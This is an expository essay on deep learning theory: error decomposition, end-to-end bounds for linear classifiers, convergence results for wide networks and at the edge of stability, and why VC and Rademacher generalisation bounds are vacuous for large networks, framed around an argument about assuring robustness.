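# Missing proofs of convergence and generalisation in deep learning, the curse of dimensionality, and the assurance of robustness

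## What a guarantee for a learning system would say

Deep learning is a way of building software from examples. Engineers choose a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, and a computer tunes those constants until the function's outputs match known answers. Image recognition, machine translation and chatbots all use it. Most of its methods came from trial and error. For some older and simpler models, mathematicians can prove before seeing any examples that the tuning will succeed and that the result will work about as well on new cases as on the examples.

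Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, credit classical theory with clean end-to-end guarantees for simple learning systems, but say that deep networks perform better than this theory can guarantee or explain. No comparable proof covers deep networks as engineers build and train them. This gap matters most where failures have serious consequences. Berner, Grohs and colleagues (2021), in *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning*, name medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and robotics as fields where users need considerable control and predictability. Knowing what such a proof contains helps in judging whether its absence also prevents anyone from showing that a network is dependable.

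### A network and its training

A network takes in a list of numbers x, such as the grey levels of an image's pixels, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of constants called weights, adds a further constant to each result, and then applies a fixed nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer omits the nonlinear function. A toy network with three inputs, layers of four and six units, and one output has (3·4 + 4) + (4·6 + 6) + (6·1 + 1) = 53 adjustable constants. Networks in practical use have millions or billions. The term "weights" usually covers all of these constants, including the added ones.

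In a yes-or-no task, the right answer y is +1 or −1, and the sign of the network's output f(x) is its prediction. A loss scores one prediction against the right answer. The obvious loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, but it is useless for tuning the weights, because a tiny change in them almost never changes it. Engineers therefore train with a smooth substitute such as the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). This loss is close to zero when the output is large in magnitude and has the right sign, and it grows roughly in proportion to the output's magnitude when the sign is wrong.

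The empirical risk is the average loss on the training data. The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example from the same distribution. Users care about the population risk, but nobody can compute it because the distribution is unknown. The generalisation gap is the population risk minus the empirical risk. The two risks are linked by the assumption that the training examples and the cases the system will meet later are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn separately from one fixed distribution.

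Training usually means gradient descent. The gradient of the empirical risk is the list of its slopes with respect to every weight, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Each update moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η is the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent, the version in common use, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Nothing in this procedure is hidden. Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value along the way, and they put the difficulty of a theory down to complexity: the updates are nonlinear, and a very large number of weights affect one another.

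### Three sources of error

Even a perfect model can have a population risk above zero, because labels may be noisy. Write R* for the lowest population risk that any function at all could reach. The distance between R* and the population risk of the trained model then has three sources. The network may be unable to represent a good answer, whatever its weights (approximation error). Training may fail to find the best weights available (optimisation error). And weights that do well on the training data may do worse on new data (generalisation error). Berner and colleagues put this into one inequality:

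population risk − R* ≤ optimisation error + 2 × generalisation error + approximation error

The factor of 2 appears because the proof counts the generalisation error twice. The trained model's population risk exceeds its empirical risk by at most the generalisation error. That empirical risk exceeds the empirical risk of the best model in the class by at most the optimisation error. The best model's empirical risk exceeds its population risk by at most the generalisation error again, and its population risk exceeds R* by the approximation error.

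Generalisation error here means the largest gap between population and empirical risk over all models in the class. The definition includes every model, although training returns only one, because training uses the data to choose that model. The ordinary law of large numbers applies only to a model fixed beforehand, whereas a bound on the gap for all models at once holds for whichever one training chooses. Statisticians call such a bound uniform convergence, which is unrelated to the convergence of training.

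For the approximation part of the problem, a classical theorem guarantees that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded, closed region as closely as one likes, provided that the layer is wide enough and its nonlinear function is not a polynomial. The theorem does not provide the required width or a method for finding the weights. Widening the network also loosens the bound in the inequality above, because a larger class of models is more likely to contain one that matches the training data by luck.

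Some assumption about the data is unavoidable. The no-free-lunch theorem, which Berner and colleagues also cite, shows that for every learning algorithm there is a distribution on which its risk approaches R* arbitrarily slowly. The three-part split is also limited, because it concerns average loss on a fixed distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists robustness and distribution shift (when the data met in use differ from the training and test data) among the questions that approximation, optimisation and generalisation do not settle by themselves.

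### A linear classifier from end to end

The simplest useful model is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results to get f(x) = w·x, and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. Suppose that the weight vector w has length (norm) at most B, that every input has length at most R, and that the loss, as a function of the output, is convex and has slope at most 1. Convex means that a straight line between two points of the graph never runs below the graph, so training cannot settle in any dip other than the lowest one. The logistic loss meets both conditions.

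Optimisation comes first. Start at w = 0 and take T steps of gradient descent with learning rate η = B/(R√T), pulling w back to length B whenever a step carries it beyond. Let w* be the best weights within the limit, and follow the squared distance from w to w*. It starts at B² or less. Because the loss is convex, a step reduces it by at least 2η times the current excess loss (the empirical risk at w minus that at w*), apart from an overshoot of at most η²R². A squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the excess losses cannot add up to much. Summing over the T steps gives

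average excess loss ≤ B²/(2ηT) + ηR²/2 = BR/√T

and, by convexity again, the average of all the weight vectors visited does at least as well. Berner and colleagues state the theorem for B = R = 1, where the limit is 1/√T, and for stochastic gradients, where it holds in expectation. With BR = 10 and a million steps, the optimisation error is at most 0.01.

For generalisation, the standard tool is Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can match random noise. Each training input is given a random sign by coin toss, and the complexity is the agreement between these signs and the outputs of the best-matching model in the class, averaged over the tosses. A class that can match any pattern of signs could also match accidents of the training sample. To bound the generalisation gap, the proof uses an imaginary second sample of the same size, whose average loss stands in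 for the population risk. Both samples come from the same distribution, so randomly swapping examples between them does not change the expected result. These swaps are equivalent to random signs, and each sample contributes one Rademacher complexity, so the expected gap is at most twice that complexity.

For linear classifiers, the weights that agree best with the random signs point along the signed sum of the inputs, so the agreement is B/n times the length of that sum. Inputs with independent random signs largely cancel, so the sum of n vectors of length at most R has an expected length of at most R√n, rather than the Rn possible without cancellation. The complexity is therefore at most BR/√n, the bound given in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026). *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) derives a slightly sharper bound, using the root-mean-square length of the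 inputs instead of the maximum. Passing the outputs through a loss of slope at most 1 does not increase the complexity, but a steeper loss would raise it in proportion to the slope. The bound for several classes in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) includes the slope and the square root of the number of classes as factors.

The generalisation gap is therefore at most 2BR/√n, or 0.02 for a million examples, plus a confidence term for the chance of an unrepresentative sample. For losses between 0 and 1 and a failure probability δ, *Structure-aware error bounds for linear classification with the zero-one loss* (2017) gives this term as 3√(ln(2/δ)/2n), which is about 0.005 at δ = 1%. The term grows with the range of the loss. With BR = 10 the logistic loss can reach 10, which would raise the term to 0.05, more than the 0.02 from the first part of the bound. A variant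 of the theorem that uses the complexity averaged over samples has a smaller term, 10·√(ln(1/δ)/2n), or 0.015.

Suppose training ends with an average logistic loss of 0.065 on the million examples. With 99% confidence, the population risk is at most 0.065 + 0.02 + 0.015 = 0.10. The logistic loss on a misclassified example is at least ln 2, about 0.69, so the classifier gets fewer than 15% of fresh examples wrong, a bound that requires no test set. Another bound requires no data at all. With probability at least 98% over the draw of the training sample, the trained classifier's population risk will exceed that of the best classifier in the class by at most 0.01 + 0.02 plus two confidence terms, or about 0.06.

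### What the linear guarantee costs

The limits BR/√T and 2BR/√n are the same for ten input variables as for ten million, as long as B and R stay the same. The number of variables can still affect the limits through the lengths, though only as a square root. For example, a greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, with each pixel between 0 and 1, can have length √784 = 28, so keeping BR at 10 then requires B to be below 0.36.

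The limit B on the weights is also necessary. Doubling every weight doubles every output without changing any classification, so large outputs can be evidence of a good classifier only once the scale of the weights is fixed. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, identifies the relevant quantity as the ratio of B to the margin, the amount by which outputs clear zero on the correct side. The outputs for two inputs can differ by at most B times the distance between them. The guarantee is useful only for data in which a flat boundary separates the two classes with a wide gap.

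Plenty of data are not like that. One example has two inputs that are each +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, and the right answer is "yes" when the two agree. No flat boundary separates the cases, and the linear classifier with the lowest logistic loss has all its weights at zero, so it does no better than guessing. The guarantee still holds, but it only ensures that training will find something within 0.06 of that classifier. The failure is at least easy to detect, since the empirical risk stays near 0.69 however long training runs.

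The traditional remedy was for an expert to convert the raw input into a fixed list of features, such as the product of the two inputs in this example, and train a linear classifier on them. Both proofs still hold, because the output is linear in the weights. A deep network instead adjusts the features during training, which lets it represent far more functions. But weights in one layer then multiply weights in another, so the empirical risk is no longer convex, the short calculation of the complexity no longer applies, and neither proof holds.

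### The argument from missing proofs

From this loss some people draw a conclusion about safety. It concerns robustness, meaning that a system keeps giving the right output under a stated set of changes to the input or to the data distribution, and assurance, meaning justified confidence, backed by evidence others can inspect, that a system meets a stated requirement. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

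1. No theorem shows that training, for networks as engineers use them, reaches a good solution.
2. No theorem shows in advance that the solution will hold on new data.
3. So nothing proved rules out a need for data that grows exponentially with the number of input variables.
4. Tests cannot cover the possible inputs.

Therefore nobody can assure the robustness of a deep network.

According to premises 1 and 2, deep networks lack the two bounds that the linear classifier has. KDnuggets' *Deep Learning and the Triumph of Empiricism* gives an old and blunt version of premise 1, contrasting the exact solution of linear regression and the guaranteed convergence of logistic regression with the general lack of guarantees in deep learning. Premise 3 concerns the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in the data or computation a task needs as the number of inputs grows. The linear classifier's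 bounds prevented this growth, and the thought is that without such bounds nothing does. Premise 4 rules out the obvious reply that engineers can simply test the system. If each pixel of a 28 × 28 image takes one of 256 values, there are about 10^1888 possible images, and no test set contains a noticeable fraction of them.

Hartmann and Richter (2023) provide material for most of these steps in *Transgressing the boundaries*. They ask how anyone can expect training runs to converge consistently, and who guarantees that good results carry over to slightly shifted data. They describe the exponential demand for data in high dimensions, and they object that a good average is not enough in safety-critical uses, where one wants to know about the worst case. They do not draw the final conclusion. They propose looking for better measures of uncertainty in Bayesian neural networks, which replace each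 single weight with a probability distribution, but they concede that the computations are still too heavy or too inaccurate for many practical uses.

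## Convergence: what is proved about training

The bound on the linear classifier's optimisation error needed a convex loss, which a deep network does not have. Premise 1 of the argument from missing proofs holds that no other theorem bounds this error for deep networks. Mathematicians have still proved quite a lot about training networks. A theorem's value depends largely on where it shows that training ends up.

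At a stationary point the gradient of the empirical risk is zero, so gradient descent stops. At a local minimum no nearby setting of the weights has a lower loss, and at a global minimum no setting does. When the loss is convex, every stationary point is a global minimum, but a deep network's loss can have stationary points that are not local minima and local minima that are not global.

A very small network shows this. Consider again the task with two inputs, each +1 or −1, where the right answer is "yes" when they agree. Two hidden neurons solve it. One computes max(0, x₁ + x₂), the other computes max(0, −x₁ − x₂), and the output is their sum minus 1, which gives +1 when the inputs agree and −1 when they differ. Suppose training starts with every weight at zero. A small change in the output weights has no effect because both hidden neurons output zero, and a small change in the hidden weights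 has no effect because the output weights are zero. Raising the constant in the last layer helps the "yes" cases exactly as much as it hurts the "no" cases. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent stays where it is, with a logistic loss of 0.69, the same as guessing. This point is stationary but not a local minimum, since a small move of all the weights towards the solution lowers the loss. Engineers routinely use random starting weights, which avoid this particular trap.

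### The descent lemma

The most general result about gradient descent needs no convexity. Write f for the loss, w for the weights and g for the gradient at w, and suppose that the curvature of f is at most L in every direction. In other words, the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, never exceeds L. The loss then stays below a parabola of curvature L:

f(w + Δ) ≤ f(w) + g·Δ + (L/2)|Δ|²

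A step of gradient descent is Δ = −ηg, and putting it in gives

f(new) ≤ f(old) − η(1 − ηL/2)|g|²

If η is at most 1/L, the bracket is at least 1/2, so each step lowers the loss by at least (η/2)|g|². This is the descent lemma. The total fall over T steps cannot be more than f(start) − f(best), where f(best) is the lowest value that the loss can take. The T squared gradients therefore add up to at most 2(f(start) − f(best))/η, and the smallest of them is no larger than their average:

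smallest |g|² ≤ 2(f(start) − f(best))/(ηT)

Suppose the loss starts 1 above its lowest value, η is 0.01 and training runs for a million steps. At some step, the squared length of the gradient is at most 0.0002, so its length is at most about 0.014. Halving this bound on the length takes four times as many steps.

So training comes close to a stationary point at a known speed, but the bound gives no information about how good that point is. It uses f(best) only to limit how far the loss can fall in total. The all-zero network above is at a stationary point from its first step, yet it does no better than chance. The linear case avoids this problem because its loss is convex, so a small slope within a bounded distance of the best weights implies a small excess loss.

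The lemma also needs a finite L. ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, has a kink at zero, so the loss of a ReLU network has kinks too. Du, Poczós and colleagues wrote in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2018) that the only earlier result they knew of for the network they studied was convergence to a stationary point.

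One way forward is to show that bad stationary points do not exist. If every local minimum is global, and every other stationary point has a direction in which the loss curves downwards, then gradient descent with a little added noise finds a global minimum in reasonable time. Some networks nearly meet these conditions. Du and colleagues describe earlier proofs that a network with one hidden layer has zero training error at every local minimum where the loss is differentiable, as long as the number of neurons times the number of inputs is at least the number of examples. But nobody could show that gradient descent ends at a point where the loss is differentiable rather than at a kink.

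Small networks can get stuck during training. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (2021) reports an experiment in which networks were trained to imitate a smaller "teacher" network with two inputs. A network with five hidden neurons was large enough to match the teacher perfectly, but training could fail to find that solution. Training succeeded with 20, 100 and 1,000 neurons, though why it worked at the intermediate width of 20 was still an open mathematical question. Extra width seems to help, and most of the theorems about global minima rely on networks being very wide.

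### Why very wide networks reach a global minimum

Du and colleagues studied a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons and the output

f(x) = (1/√m) × (a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + … + aₘ·max(0, wₘ·x))

Each aᵣ is set to +1 or −1 at random and stays fixed. The weights wᵣ also start at random, but gradient descent adjusts them to reduce the squared error on n training examples. The proof depends on the factor 1/√m. If every neuron moves a distance of order 1/√m in a direction that reduces the error, each changes the output by about 1/√m × 1/√m = 1/m, and all m change it by about 1, which is enough to correct a prediction. Each neuron therefore has to move less in a wider network.

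Over such short distances a straight-line approximation is very accurate:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

where w₀ stands for the starting weights and ∇f for the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is not linear in the input x, but it is linear in w. Training therefore amounts to fitting a linear model whose features are the slopes of the starting network, and for a linear model the loss is convex again.

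Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out the limiting case of infinite width. Their kernel assigns to each pair of inputs the inner product of the two gradients, which measures how far a training step on one input shifts the output for the other. In an ordinary network the kernel changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved, for networks of any depth with a smooth nonlinear function, that the kernel tends to a fixed one as the layers widen and stays fixed throughout training. For the squared error, the list r of errors on the n training examples then obeys a linear differential equation,

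dr/dt = −K r

where K is the n × n table of kernel values, up to a constant scale. If the smallest eigenvalue λ of K is above zero, every component of the error decays at least as fast as e^(−λt), and the training loss goes to zero. No loss can be lower, so this is a global minimum.

For a finite network, Du and colleagues had to show that the table changes too little to matter. Let λ₀ be its smallest eigenvalue at infinite width. It is positive whenever no two training inputs are parallel, a condition that most real data sets meet. The proof combines two facts:

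- The slope of a ReLU neuron depends only on whether the neuron is on or off for a given input. A neuron can switch only if its starting value for that input was close to zero. If no neuron moves further than a distance of order δλ₀/n², few of them switch, and the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 with probability at least 1 − δ.
- As long as the eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the errors shrink exponentially. Training is then over so soon that no neuron travels further than √n × |r(0)|/(√m·λ₀), where |r(0)|, the length of the initial error list, is at most of order √(n/δ).

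Each fact guarantees the condition that the other needs, provided that the weights move less than the distance allowed. This requires n/(√(δm)·λ₀) < δλ₀/n², which gives a width m of order n^6/(λ₀^4·δ^3). Above that width, gradient descent reaches zero training loss with high probability, even though the loss is neither convex nor smooth.

### The price in width

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs for testing image classifiers, has n = 50,000 training images, so n^6 is about 1.6 × 10^28. This leaves out a constant, and the other factors only increase the figure, because δ is below 1 and λ₀ cannot exceed 1/2. Each image has 3,072 input numbers, so such a layer would contain about 5 × 10^31 weights. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) reports that, in practice, roughly a million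 weights are enough to fit CIFAR-10, even with random labels.

The guaranteed speed of convergence is just as far from practice. Du and colleagues use a learning rate of order λ₀/n². If λ₀ is as large as possible and the unknown constant is taken as 1, the bound on the squared error takes about 20 billion steps to fall by a factor of e.

*Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) calls this width requirement stringent, though it was mild next to those for deeper networks. Zou and Gu (2019), in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks*, mention conditions as high as n^24 and prove a milder one. Other authors have since cut the requirement a long way:

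- For ReLU networks, *Demystifying the Global Convergence Puzzle of Learning Over-parameterized ReLU Nets* (2022) brings the width down to the order of n^3, times the cube of a logarithm.
- In *Towards moderate overparameterization* (2019) the condition applies to weights rather than neurons. A network with one hidden layer needs more than n² of them, times a factor that depends on the training inputs. For CIFAR-10, n² is 2.5 billion weights, or about 800,000 neurons.
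- A width proportional to n is enough in *Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual Networks* (2019). Residual networks are deep networks in which each block adds a correction to its own input.

In general, a network with fewer weights than training examples cannot fit arbitrary labels. Bombari and colleagues prove that, for n examples, about n weights between the last two hidden layers are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, layers of about √n neurons would be enough, or 224 for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. But the condition contains the eighth power of log n, which is about 190 million at this size, so taken literally it requires layers about three million neurons wide. The theorem concerns very large n, and neither figure is a design rule. It also requires a smooth nonlinear activation function, and its guarantee for gradient descent requires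 specially chosen starting weights.

*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proves convergence for very narrow networks. With n training examples, about 8·log(n/ε) neurons suffice for a failure probability of order ε, which is about 120 neurons for 50,000 examples and ε = 1%. However, the number of input variables must be at least of order n². With so many variables, random inputs are almost at right angles to one another, and fitting one example hardly disturbs the rest. Constants aside, CIFAR-10 would need images with billions of input numbers, and the 3,072 they have are enough for only about 55 examples. The theorem also assumes infinitely small training steps and a condition on the sizes of the starting weights that the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used software library, are very unlikely to meet.

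### Fixed features

Even if an engineer could build a network that wide, the theorems that rest on the straight-line approximation describe training in which the hidden neurons stay almost exactly where they started. Each neuron still responds to the same pattern as it did before training. The result is again a linear model on fixed features, except that the features are chosen at random instead of by an expert.

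Dana and colleagues describe this "lazy" regime as one where training converges but the model is essentially linear. The networks that engineers use, by contrast, adjust their features. Zhao likewise says that a theorem about lazy training may explain convergence at large width without explaining feature learning. According to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, the linear approximation extends to nonlinear models in general when they are trained by gradient descent, so it can hardly explain what networks do better than other models.

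The width can also grow with a factor of 1/m in front of the sum instead of 1/√m. The neurons then have to move a substantial distance to change the output, and their features change with them. Several groups have proved convergence to a global minimum in this setting, called the mean-field regime, but Dana and colleagues point out that those proofs hold only for infinitely many neurons. Their own theorem does not depend on the lazy regime, but it requires an extreme number of inputs.

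### Hard data sets

A guarantee that covers every network and every data set is almost certainly impossible. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest (1992) considered a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron, each of which outputs one of two values depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any choice of weights classifies every example in a given training set correctly. A method that decided this quickly in every case would also give fast methods for many famous problems that have no known fast method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

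The proof converts one of those problems into a training set. The problem is to divide some objects into two camps so that no group in a given list of overlapping groups lies wholly in one camp. Each object becomes an input variable. The point where all inputs are zero is a positive example, each object on its own is a negative example, and each whole group is a positive example. The two hidden neurons define two flat boundaries, and a few extra examples force the output neuron to accept only points on the correct side of both. Each single object must then lie beyond at least one boundary, which determines its camp. If all members of a group were in the same camp, the boundary they share would also exclude the group's own point, and the network would misclassify it. Weights that fit every example therefore give a valid division of the objects.

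This is a theorem about the worst data sets, and photographs or sentences may be nothing like them. It also fixes the size of the network. A larger network can often fit the same examples easily, and Blum and Rivest themselves gave a case in which a richer representation makes a hard training problem easier. Nor does the theorem rule out weights that get nearly everything right. It does show that any useful guarantee must assume something about the data or allow the network to grow, as the wide-network theorems do. (Hardness results about computing networks that are stable under small changes to the input are a separate matter, which concerns robustness.)

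### Neurons that never switch on

A newer negative result applies to the training methods that engineers use. *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) proves that stochastic gradient descent fails to reach a global minimum of the empirical risk with probability tending to one as ReLU networks grow. The theorem also covers Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size separately for each weight, and several other methods. This appears to contradict the wide-network theorems.

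A ReLU neuron in the first hidden layer may start with weights that make its weighted sum negative for every possible input. Do and colleagues call such a neuron inactive. Its output is always zero and small changes in its weights have no effect, so its part of the gradient is zero. Gradient-based methods therefore never change its weights, which is why the theorem holds for any learning rates, including negative ones.

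A neuron with one input between 0 and 1 is inactive if its added constant and the sum of that constant and its weight are both negative. If the weight and constant are drawn from a standard normal distribution, this happens with probability 3/8. In a layer of 100 such neurons, the chance of fewer than three inactive ones is below 10^−17. The second half of the proof shows that three inactive neurons always strictly raise the lowest loss the network can reach. Roughly, this is because three spare neurons can form a narrow bump that improves the output at one badly fitted example without changing it at the others.

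That step requires at least one badly fitted example. Do and colleagues assume that the lowest achievable training loss is above zero, with probability tending to one as the networks grow. They also assume that no two inputs coincide, so a large enough network could fit any fixed data set exactly. The first assumption can therefore hold only if the data set grows with the network. Their result is consistent with the wide-network theorems, which cover the opposite case, where the network has more weights than it needs and can reach zero loss. In that case, inactive neurons do no harm because the active ones can fit the data without them.

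The theorem's practical importance is less clear. The width at which it applies depends heavily on the number of inputs. With 3,072 inputs between 0 and 1, a neuron is off for every possible input only if its constant is negative and outweighs the sum of all its positive weights. If all the starting values come from a standard normal distribution, that sum is around 1,200 and the constant is typically around 1, so no layer that anyone could build would contain such a neuron by chance. A neuron that is off for all the training images but not for every possible input is just as stuck, but the proof does not rely on such neurons. The theorem also does not give the size of the shortfall, which could be tiny. Do and colleagues stress that training may well succeed by reaching a loss strictly above the optimum but not far from it. For the networks they cover, they rule out convergence to a global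 minimum as the explanation of that success.

### The edge of stability

The descent lemma does not guarantee that training reaches a global minimum, and experiments have cast doubt on whether it even describes ordinary training.

On a parabola with curvature a, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηa. With a = 20 and η = 0.09, the factor is −0.8, so the weights oscillate around the minimum and converge. With η = 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and the oscillations grow. The boundary between the two cases is a = 2/η, where the bracket in the descent lemma also reaches zero. Nobody knows the sharpness of a network's loss in advance, so engineers choose η by trial and error. Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022) recount in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* that, because training works, people generally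 assumed this trial and error leads to a learning rate below 2/sharpness.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness during training. They computed each gradient on the whole training set instead of a random batch, to rule out sampling noise as an explanation. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 0.01, the critical sharpness is 200. The measured sharpness rose to that value, and the weights then began to swing back and forth along the most sharply curved direction, further each time, as on the parabola. The loss jumped about 215 steps later.

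On a parabola the swings would have kept growing. Here the loss began to fall again, unevenly from step to step but steadily over longer stretches, while the sharpness stayed at or slightly above 2/η. When Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate during training from 2/200 to 2/300, the sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped only when it reached the new value of 2/η. They found the same pattern in convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and in a small Transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, trained on text.

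Here the limit on curvature fails. The descent lemma guarantees that the loss falls only if the sharpness along the path stays below 2/η, and the sharpness rises until it breaks this condition. A small enough learning rate would restore the guarantee, but training would take many more steps. When Cohen and colleagues followed the path of infinitely small steps in VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To meet the lemma's condition, the learning rate would have to stay below 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps. At a learning rate of 0.16, the same network finished in 329 steps.

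These are measurements, and the precise rule holds only when gradients are computed on the whole training set. With random batches the sharpness does not settle at a predictable value, although larger learning rates and smaller batches keep it lower. Cohen and colleagues did not know why the sharpness rises or what stops training from diverging.

Arora and colleagues proved a partial result for two altered versions of gradient descent. One divides each gradient by its own length, so that all steps are equally long, and the other minimises the square root of the loss. In both, if the learning rate is small enough, the loss first falls smoothly, and then the weights jump back and forth across the floor of a valley while drifting towards its flatter parts. The proof needs an occasional tiny random nudge, but the experiments did not. Later theories, such as central flows and a learning-rate theory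 based on convex optimisation, predict a good deal about training but do not guarantee where it ends.

Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness rises less in wider networks, and in the infinite-width limit of Jacot and colleagues the curvature hardly changes. Standard networks at practical learning rates train at the edge of stability, but the wide-network theorems apply where this effect fades.

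### What is left of premise 1

Premise 1 is correct about existing theorems. The global guarantees require enormous widths, enormous numbers of inputs or special starting conditions, and most describe networks that do not learn features. The descent lemma applies more widely, but engineers violate its condition whenever they train at a reasonable speed. Even when the condition holds, the lemma guarantees only a stationary point, which may not be a good solution.

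The premise matters less to the argument about safety than it first seems to. Anyone who has trained a network can compute its empirical risk, and because a loss cannot be negative, the optimisation error is never larger than that risk. A network that finishes with an average logistic loss of 0.065 has an optimisation error of at most 0.065, regardless of its depth or how it was trained. A convergence theorem would have guaranteed this before training began, which would help with planning and might prevent some failed runs, but the measurement works just as well for judging the finished network.

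It works less well when the loss stays high. In tasks with no single right answer, such as predicting the next word of a text, even the best possible weights leave a substantial loss, and we cannot tell from the measured value how much of it better training could have removed. Hartmann and Richter's worry about whether training runs converge consistently also remains, and a convergence theorem would not fully resolve it. As *Towards moderate overparameterization* notes, an overparameterised network, one with enough weights to fit its training data exactly, may have infinitely many global minima. Networks at different minima give the same outputs on the training examples but can give different outputs on any other input. The theorem of Du and colleagues holds even for randomly drawn labels, and a network that fits those perfectly has learned nothing that could help with a new example.

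## Why classical generalisation bounds say nothing about large networks

A network that classifies all its training data correctly has a training error of zero, so its error rate on fresh examples equals its generalisation gap. Premise 2 of the argument from missing proofs is that no theorem limits this gap in advance. A theorem did limit the gap for the linear classifier, by bounding it for every classifier in the class at once. The same method gives true bounds for deep networks, but for large networks these bounds are usually above 100%.

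### The price of choosing after seeing the data

A model that guesses at random on 20 yes-or-no examples has a 2^−20 chance, about one in a million, of getting them all right. A perfect score from a model picked before the scores were known would therefore be strong evidence that it was not guessing. But if the best of a million guessing models is picked afterwards, there is a 61% chance that it has a perfect score, and it will still get half of all new examples wrong. A guarantee for the chosen model therefore has to account for all the models that could have been chosen.

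The simplest guarantee does this by counting. For one model fixed beforehand, a standard inequality (Hoeffding's) limits the probability that the gap exceeds ε to e^(−2nε²). For N models, the probability that any of the gaps exceeds ε is at most N times that. Setting the result equal to a failure probability δ gives

gap ≤ √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

For a million models, 20 examples and δ = 1%, the bound is 0.68, which is consistent with the true error rate of 0.5. With 10,000 examples, it falls to 0.03. The bound depends on the number of models N only through its logarithm, so it can be small even for very large classes.

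A network's weights vary continuously, which makes N infinite. But on n examples the models can produce at most 2^n different patterns of yes-or-no answers, and the proof can count patterns instead of models. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it can produce every possible pattern on them. The VC dimension, after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter:

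VC(H) = the largest k for which H produces all 2^k patterns on some x₁, …, x_k

Straight lines in a plane can shatter three points that do not lie on one line, but they cannot shatter any set of four. For example, no line produces the pattern in which the right answer is "yes" only when two binary inputs agree. The VC dimension of lines is therefore 3. Beyond three points, the number of patterns lines can produce grows far more slowly than 2^n. On 100 points, they produce fewer than 750,000 of the roughly 10^30 possible patterns.

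*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) describes the central theorem of this theory: a class has uniform convergence for every data distribution if and only if its capacity is finite. For yes-or-no tasks, the capacity is the VC dimension. The bound on the gap is of order √(capacity/n).

Rademacher complexity, which gave the bound for the linear classifier, measures capacity on the inputs actually in hand. With random signs σᵢ of +1 or −1, it is

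R(H) = the average over all signs of max over h in H of (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ)) / n

If the models output +1 or −1 and the class H shatters the training inputs, then for every pattern of signs there is a model that matches it, and the Rademacher complexity R(H) is 1. The expected gap between the training and test error rates is at most R(H), so the bound guarantees only that the gap is at most 100%, which is true of any two error rates.

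### A bound of 900%

ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has 1,281,167 training images. For a network with a capacity of 10^8, the bound is of order

√(10^8 / 1,281,167) ≈ 9

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is vacuous. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take ten billion images, again leaving out constants. (With 1,000 categories a relative of the VC dimension takes its place, but the calculation is the same.)

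The bounds are no more informative for smaller networks trained on smaller data sets. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) gives the standard bound for a ReLU network of depth d and width h, trained on n examples, as of order dh/√n. For five layers of 1,024 neurons and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, this is about 21.

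Such figures might come from a loose estimate of capacity. A network with 10^8 weights might use them so inefficiently that its real capacity is far lower, and a better proof would then give a useful bound.

### Networks that memorise random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested the capacity of ordinary image networks. They replaced the label of every training image with a random one and trained the networks with the same learning rates and other settings as before. In the runs below, they switched off all regularisers, which are techniques that discourage overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

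| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

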